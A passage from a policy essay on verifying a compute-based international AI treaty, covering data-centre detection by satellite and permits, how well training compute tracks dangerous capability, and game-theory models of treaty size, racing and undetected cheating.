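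The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI usually groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart. The research firm SemiAnalysis groups linked campuses over a wider area, which puts Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. The wider definition makes sense if a developer can train one model across several campuses, but an inspector would still have to visit each campus.

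The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 could now complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two days at 40% of peak speed. As the biggest sites grow, they may hold a larger share of the world's chips, but a run of that size also becomes possible at smaller, less conspicuous sites.

### How outsiders find a data centre

A large AI data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

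Cooling also shows how big the site is, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow through the towers, as given in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

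Most estimates are less exact. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

Epoch needs to know which chips a data centre uses to convert its power into compute. It often infers this from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. A wrong guess can distort the compute estimate more than an error in the power estimate, because new chips perform far more operations per watt than old ones.

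Permits can reveal a planned data centre before there is anything to photograph. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may state the number of generators, the address and the owner. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch estimated each building's total power from six sources of evidence, including the cooling and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

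Companies' power equipment also doesn't always match the paperwork. When civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, they believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.

Satellite searches that find the largest data centres could still miss one large enough to cross the American legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the 29,000 H100-equivalents needed to reach that threshold in 100 days would draw only about 25 megawatts, and Epoch AI says it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Satellite images also rarely show who is using the chips or whether a training run is under way.

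### The gap in China

Coverage is weakest in China, where outsiders can find fewer permits and company disclosures to check against the images, and where substations are often inside buildings. Even so, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in some detail.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded it as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They concluded that three of the four finished buildings in the other zones were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and others showed coloured ghost images around the fans, a sign that the blades were moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also cites parked cars and a local government notice about the fourth building.

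They estimated that the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's compute at the time and is about 5% of its latest figure. The interval is wide partly because they inferred the chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the estimate was 89,000 until a revision on 6 November.

After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of that size would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents. China had perhaps 1.7 million at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so most of its compute must be in smaller data centres or in large ones that the search missed. Smaller data centres would give inspectors many more sites to visit per unit of compute than in the United States, and inspectors would still have to find any large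 ones that the search missed.

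## Whether training compute still indicates dangerous capability

The argument for a compute-based treaty starts from the claim that the most dangerous AI needs very large amounts of compute. This still holds fairly well for the first developer to reach a new ability, but much less well for later actors, who can get the same ability by doing a smaller training run, training on the first model's answers, or downloading a model someone else has trained.

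### The link between compute and benchmark scores

A model gets predictably better at its training task, such as predicting the next word, as its training compute grows. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* cites these scaling laws in its case for governing compute. But predicting text well isn't dangerous in itself, so benchmark scores are more relevant evidence of dangerous capability.

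Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They built the scale without any data on compute, so their method did not force the two to be linked. They then found that capability rises by about the same amount each time training compute grows tenfold:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

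Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama separates the two, because Meta used the same recipe throughout each generation. The average k was 0.168, so tenfold more compute adds about 0.39 points.

GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By the formula, achieving that gain through compute alone would have required about 500 times as much compute, or roughly 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI used far less. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better methods and data, and from letting the model reason for longer.

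The developers of the strongest models have a lot of compute. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI lists both companies among the five developers that probably had the most compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

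Companies with more compute also have more money, staff and data, so this doesn't prove that compute made the difference. The largest run also doesn't always produce the best model. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, but Ho and colleagues give it the same score as OpenAI's o3 and a lower one than GPT-5. A developer's total compute seems to be a better guide than the size of any one run. All of these benchmarks test general abilities such as mathematics and coding. They don't measure how well a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, though a model that does well on them is probably better at that too.

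### Better methods reduce the compute needed

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less training compute. The name is slightly misleading, because it usually includes better data as well as better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of threefold a year, at which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. For a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, the same rate gives:

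after two years: 10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

after four years: 10^26 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A 100-day run would need about 29,000 H100s at first, 3,200 after two years and 360 after four. Chips also get cheaper, so the hardware cost would fall from about $1 billion to about $4 million in four years.

The true rate could be much higher than threefold, a figure from a 2024 paper by Ho and others that covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested individual innovations experimentally.

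| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | What it covers | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold | Selected innovations in pre-training | 2.9 years |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Models at the frontier of capability | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | All training, including post-training | 1 year |
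| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 7 to 10 months |

No single row is very reliable. To estimate the rate, researchers need models with a known release date, known training compute and comparable scores, and few models have all three. Some researchers pick a score and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. With only a handful of points, this method has produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Others use statistical models that falsely assume every developer has equally good methods at any given time. But a simple comparison also suggests fast progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this and other GPT models, Epoch AI derives a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

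A treaty that capped training compute might also slow algorithmic progress. Earlier work estimated a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs grow. For example, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two such innovations: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

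If that is right, much of developers' measured progress came from training larger models, and a cap would stop progress from that source. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws the related conclusion that limits on algorithmic research would probably fail if compute kept growing. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the 88% figure depends on extrapolating their results to about 10^23 FLOP. Better data may matter just as much, and developers could keep improving it under a cap.

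### The price of using a model is a different measure

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) reported that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question. These figures are for running a finished model on the test questions, and they are a poor guide to the cost of training one.

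The cost of using a model can fall because chips get cheaper, software runs models more efficiently, or companies accept lower profits. It can also fall because a developer spent more on training. The compute needed to run a model depends mainly on its number of parameters, while training compute depends on parameters multiplied by training tokens. A developer that halves the parameters and quadruples the tokens therefore doubles its training compute but halves the compute needed for each answer.

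Using 13-fold in the worked example above would therefore be a mistake. The decline also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls about 75-fold a year when a score is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms by using only open models and dividing out the fall in chip prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, but this estimate is also based on the price of running models.

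### Reinforcement learning and inference

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts at problems. OpenAI probably made o1 by training GPT-4o further in this way, using less than 10% of its pre-training compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. Epoch AI thinks the same compute spent on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

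In 2025, the compute used for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last, because a stage that starts at 10% of pre-training compute matches it after one tenfold increase, and then both stages need the same chips. But the growth of this training has coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI found that since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

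Estimating training compute from parameters and pre-training tokens would give o1 a total no larger than GPT-4o's. Adding the reinforcement learning would raise that total by less than a tenth, too little to explain most of the difference in ability between the two models. The total would also leave out the models that grade o1's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of compute to build and run.

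Inference further weakens the link between training compute and dangerous capability. A user can get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by giving it tools such as a web browser, neither of which adds to its training compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a dangerous ability that needs a lot of inference may be available only on large clusters that a treaty would already monitor. That protection weakens as inference becomes more efficient. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

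### Training on stronger models' outputs

Distillation lets a developer copy part of a stronger model's ability without repeating its training. About 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to another model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. After distillation, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1.

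But Alibaba had already trained the base model, using an estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP or about that much, scaled down from the figure for its 72-billion-parameter version. That is thousands of times more than the distillation used. Smaller distilled models also retain less capability, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on the same test.

Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a developer that wants only a narrow ability. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, distilled models matched others that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. This weakens the first premise, because a dangerous ability, such as providing help with one kind of weapon, could be narrow.

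Leading developers can limit distillation by keeping their strongest models private or restricting who can use them, but they have trouble preventing it once a model is on sale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount in the R1 example. To build a strong reasoning model, these companies must still do some large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

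### Open weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use its abilities without doing a training run themselves. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had been about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

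The gap may be wider for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that China, whose companies make many of the leading open models, was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei could still be right, since a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and be worse at hacking. But even a 12-month delay would be short compared with the time usually needed to negotiate a treaty.

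### Why the largest developers still get there first

Better methods help the leaders too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, with growth in compute and gains in efficiency combined, the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Even on more modest assumptions, the leader stays well ahead. If it trains a model with 10^26 FLOP today and makes its runs five times larger each year, it will train with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. If methods improve threefold a year, that is more than 200 times what a follower will then need to match today's model.

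Finding better methods also takes compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran small experiments and concluded that the most important advances had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models. But other developers can copy such work quickly once they know it is possible. Several released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

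Training compute is still a reasonable guide to who will reach the next dangerous ability. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm others could do once they reach the same ability later. They may do limited harm by exploiting software flaws if the leader's newer model can find and fix those flaws. A newer model may help much less against a pathogen that someone designed with an older one.

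### What a count above a fixed line can tell a treaty planner

Counting models above 10^26 FLOP shows roughly how many large runs inspectors would have to examine and which developers are most likely to reach a new capability next. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports this use, treating a threshold as a way to select models for closer scrutiny. Compute suits this purpose because developers have to allocate most of it before training begins, before there is a model to test.

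The count cannot show how many models have a particular ability. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If methods have improved threefold a year since its release in March 2023, a developer could match it in late 2026 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP now would be about as capable as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP by the methods of early 2023, but a count of models at 10^25 FLOP would treat it the same as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in early 2023.

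A fixed compute threshold also misses more and more of the models that matter. Suppose a dangerous ability first took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the ability would take about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, developers release 40 models above 10^25 FLOP during 2027 but 23 above 10^26, so a planner who kept the threshold at 10^26 would miss about two-fifths of them. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the ability would take only 10^24 FLOP by then, and the planner would miss far more. If one developer published the weights of a model with the ability, the number of people with the ability would no longer depend on the number of models trained.

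A treaty would have to lower its ceiling regularly to keep it tied to the same level of danger. Barnett expects this and would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, arguing that governments could not restrain AI for more than a few months without some limits of this kind. Each time the ceiling fell, the treaty would cover more developers and smaller data centres, even if nobody had bought more chips.

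## Why the number of parties affects an agreement

A treaty would have to cover more developers each year. How much this matters depends on the third premise, that an agreement is easier to reach and monitor when it has fewer parties. Economists and political scientists have studied this question since the 1960s, mostly for pollution, trade and weapons. Their models largely support the premise, but in several of them the number of parties matters less than how much each party gains by cheating and how soon the others find out.

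### Free-riding

A limit on dangerous AI would protect every country, including those that did nothing to uphold it, so each would prefer to leave that work to the others. Economists call this free-riding. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the problem gets worse as a group grows, because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own contribution. Suppose that removing some danger costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to all countries together, divided equally. With two countries, each gets $50 billion and would gain even by paying the whole cost alone, but with twelve, each gets only about $8 billion, which is less than the cost.

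This example assumes that the countries divide a fixed benefit. Protection from a global catastrophe isn't divided, because India is no less safe when Brazil is safe too. If each of the twelve countries gained 50, any one of them would still pay. But a country that stops its own training removes only part of the danger when eleven others carry on, and that part shrinks as the number of others grows. So Olson's conclusion can still hold for AI, though for a slightly different reason.

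### Bargaining and punishment

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives three other reasons why states find it harder to cooperate in larger numbers. One is that a deal takes more work to reach when there are more parties. Two parties have one relationship to manage, twelve have 66 and thirty have 435. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find a common interest, with the summer of 1914, when many governments had to find one and failed.

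A larger group is also more likely to include an unreliable member, such as a government that cares little about the future or one too weak at home to detect cheating and respond to it.

Oye's last reason is that punishing a cheat harms more states when there are more parties. When two states have a deal and one breaks it, the other can stop complying too, and only the cheat suffers. With twenty states, that response also hurts the eighteen that kept their word, and some of them may then stop complying as well. An AI treaty would have this problem. If one member secretly trained a model above the ceiling and another resumed training in response, every other member would face two racing states instead of one.

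Oye's remedy is common rules and a way to punish only the state that breaks them. During the Cold War, for example, Western governments kept a shared list of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet Union, so they rarely had to argue about what counted as a breach. But states must already cooperate a good deal to set up such a system.

### Why stable coalitions are small

No court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that have to hold together without one. The UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, has published a worked version of his model, in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is:

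10 × (all countries' pollution cuts) − 0.125 × (its own cut)²

A country acting alone cuts 40 units of pollution, because each further unit would cost it more than the 10 it gets back. Treaty members also count the benefit to each other. With three members, each unit cut is worth 30 to the group, so each member cuts 120. Outsiders still cut 40 and benefit from the members' extra cuts without paying for them.

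| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has two members, an outsider gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and is assumed to join. When the treaty has three members, an outsider gets 6,200 by staying out and 5,600 by joining, so the treaty stops growing. A three-member treaty achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would.

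The number three depends on the formula used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, Barrett's model gives stable treaties of any size, from no parties to all of them. More generally, a treaty attracts many members only when it requires them to do little more than they would have done anyway.

States also deal with each other year after year, so they can threaten to stop cooperating for good if anyone cheats. In theory this threat can hold any number of states together, provided they care enough about the future. But it isn't believable, because once someone had cheated, all of them would be better off forgiving the cheat and starting again. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore allows only punishments that the other states would actually want to carry out. In the simplest case, cooperating costs a country c, and each country that cooperates gives every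 country a benefit of d. The largest number that can sustain full cooperation is:

N = 1 + c/d, rounded down

Suppose each cooperating country gives up c and receives d for every country that cooperates, including itself. If c is 149 and d is 1, an agreement among 150 countries can hold, but each gives up 149 to receive 150 and so gains only 1. If c is 4 and d is 3, 150 cooperating countries would gain 446 each, but no agreement among more than two can hold. This is because 149 countries would each have to give up a very large benefit for a while to punish one cheat, and they would rather let the cheat off.

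This counts against an ambitious AI treaty, whose supporters expect large gains from it. But a treaty can change the payoffs. Many treaties take effect only once enough states have ratified them, and Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice show in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* why states that are tempted to free-ride might still accept such a condition. An AI treaty could require ratification by both the United States and China, so that neither would have to hold back while the other raced. Barrett's formulas also assume that outsiders can't be excluded from the benefits. That is true of safety, but members could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out.

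### Racing without an agreement

Models of races describe what happens if no agreement exists. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

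A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk costs the team something only if it wins, and with n equal teams it wins just one time in n. More teams therefore means that each has less to lose by being careless. The probability of disaster is:

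1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is larger than e × n

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety, and when μ is 5, capability mostly decides the race.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
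| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, often by a lot. The exception is when capability matters most and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

The model also implies that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, which would weaken the case for a treaty with inspections. But it allows each team only one choice, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time, and it reaches a different conclusion. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become the sensible choice for both, and disaster is then certain.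 Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), likewise concludes that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

With perfect monitoring, Fudenberg and Koh's result holds for any number of firms, because each one that stops knows that all the others will see it. This is an exception to the third premise, but the result also requires every firm to trust that its rivals are rational enough to stop. Fudenberg and Koh study mistrust only between two firms, and find that the firms always race to disaster when trust is low. More firms would probably make this worse. In a group of twelve, a firm that thinks each rival is 90% likely to stop when it does can be only 31% sure that all eleven will.

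Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI companies. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Companies choose how much of their compute to devote to making AI more capable. Those that reach the end earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but moving faster adds to a risk of catastrophe that they all share. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

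Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at the speed in that scenario. The result for three companies is therefore an assumption, and only the results for other numbers of companies come from the model. He also assumes that, at a given speed, total danger is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds its own danger, having more companies can make each one race less hard, but total risk still rises as the number goes from one to five.

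In Gan's model, an agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe much more than reducing the number of companies does. Going from three companies to two lowers the probability from 75% to 53%, while a common limit on research speed lowers it to 6%, whether there are two companies or five. But the limit has to be binding, because each company would gain by breaking it. The model also doesn't include the difficulty of negotiating or enforcing the limit.

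Having few parties also doesn't guarantee a demanding agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, for example, has only six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In September 2026 they promised to adopt safety controls and undergo audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up as it would without the accord.

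### The chance that someone cheats

More parties also means more chances for one of them to cheat. Suppose that each party has a 5% chance of cheating without being caught, for instance because it has a 10% chance of cheating and inspectors miss half of all violations. Nobody knows the real figure. If the parties act independently, the chance that at least one of n parties gets away with it is:

1 − 0.95^n

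| Parties | Chance that at least one cheats undetected | Chance per party that would keep the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.1% |
| 12 | 46% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 79% | 0.4% |

A treaty with thirty parties would be as safe as a treaty with two only if each party were about fifteen times less likely to cheat undetected.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because parties might all cheat for the same reason, such as a new training method that inspectors can't detect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a method appears, that each party then has a 50% chance of using it, and that nobody can cheat otherwise. Each party's overall chance of cheating is still 5%. But the chance that at least one party cheats is 7.5% for two parties and about 10% for twelve or for thirty, so adding parties makes little difference. When cheating happens, however, it is much worse,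 because with twelve parties an average of six cheat at once.

Cheating can also spread, because a state that suspects a rival of breaking the treaty has more reason to break it too. In a larger group, some state is more likely to cheat first. But thirty governments may have more intelligence to share than two, which would lower each party's chance of cheating undetected.

The calculation also treats every party as equally dangerous. A country with a few thousand chips could not do much by cheating, however likely it was to try. For an AI treaty, the relevant count is closer to the number of parties that could secretly carry out a large training run.

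### When a few parties are enough

If most parties are unimportant, a treaty may not need them. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued against the view that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. In his models, states can end up better off after the dominant state declines, so a few large states may be able to act together. The United States and China together host more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so a deal between them would cover most of it. Allen and Yuen (2026) describe a wider move towards small, informal groups of states, which can act faster than large institutions and have a stronger sense of common purpose.

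A small group can succeed only if outsiders can't undo its work. Oye points out that two countries can open their markets to each other whatever the rest do, but an embargo on a critical technology fails if a single supplier breaks it. In AI, a deal between the United States and China would slow the largest training runs, because nobody else has enough chips to match them. It would be much less effective as a worldwide ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP, because the chips outside the two countries could in principle carry out about 100 such runs at once. Those chips make up 18% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. American companies own many of them, so Washington could order those companies to stop some of the runs.

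The small group would also find it hard to punish outsiders. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, members that punish free riders by ceasing to cooperate also harm themselves. Withholding chips would avoid this, because members would lose only sales.

### Twelve developers, two states

States sign treaties and are responsible for the companies on their territory. Ten of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP have their headquarters in the United States or China. If each government controls its own developers, those ten count as two parties. In the calculation above, that would reduce the chance of undetected cheating from 40% to 10%.

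That is a large assumption. Seven of the ten are American, and if each had a 5% chance of deceiving its own government, there would be a 30% chance that at least one did. A treaty between two states thus moves part of the monitoring problem from international inspectors to national regulators. Regulators have more legal power over a company than a foreign inspector would, but they may also want the company to win.

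Agreement can also be especially hard between just two parties. When states care about being ahead of each other, and not just about how well they do, any gain for one of two rivals is a loss for the other. Snidal later argued that this problem generally eases as the number of states grows. With more states, one that turns down a useful deal because its partner would gain more may fall behind everyone else. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, replies that this argument depends on inaccurate assumptions about how states compare themselves. If Snidal is right, bringing in other countries could make it somewhat easier for the United States and China to agree, contrary to the third premise.

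There also has to be a deal that both sides prefer to having none. If two governments would each rather have an arms race than arms control, which Oye calls deadlock, it doesn't help that there are only two of them. Some AI leaders at least say they would prefer a deal. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their governments' preferences are less clear. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), but Trump used the meeting to warn against regulation.

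Most formal models of the AI race have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China and acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be players. Such models can show why two rivals fail to stop, but not how much harder stopping would be with twelve.

### Three treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 differ widely in how many parties they bound and how much there was to monitor.

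| Treaty | Parties | What others had to watch | Time to negotiate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | About 70 large warships and the yards that could build more | Under 3 months | Lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Montreal Protocol | 29 states and the European Community at first, now almost every state | A small number of chemical producers | About 9 months | Ended nearly all production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals |
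| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Declared weapons stocks and about 5,000 industrial sites | More than 10 years | Members destroyed all declared stocks by July 2023, but some used chemical weapons |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is the closest to what advocates of a small AI treaty have in mind. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy owned most of the world's battleships, and they agreed to limit the total tonnage of each fleet and to build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. The limits on battleships largely held, although competition moved to cruisers, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed. Japan resented having a lower limit than Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave, and with so few parties, the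 loss of one was enough to end the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. It took effect in 1989 with a fairly small group of members that accounted for about 82% of world consumption, and more countries joined later. Barrett attributes its success to its payoffs. The benefits were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. Poorer countries received money to help them comply, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

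AI differs on the first point, because no leading government has yet shown that it would stop large training runs on its own. If a government believed that its own next model would probably cause a catastrophe, it would have a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and the number of parties would matter much less. The trade restrictions are easier to copy, since most countries depend on a few suppliers for their chips.

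Even this treaty did not prevent hidden cheating. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise after 2012, but scientists did not report the increase until 2018. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect the violation because the gas spreads through the atmosphere and distant stations can measure it, but a training run leaves no comparable trace.

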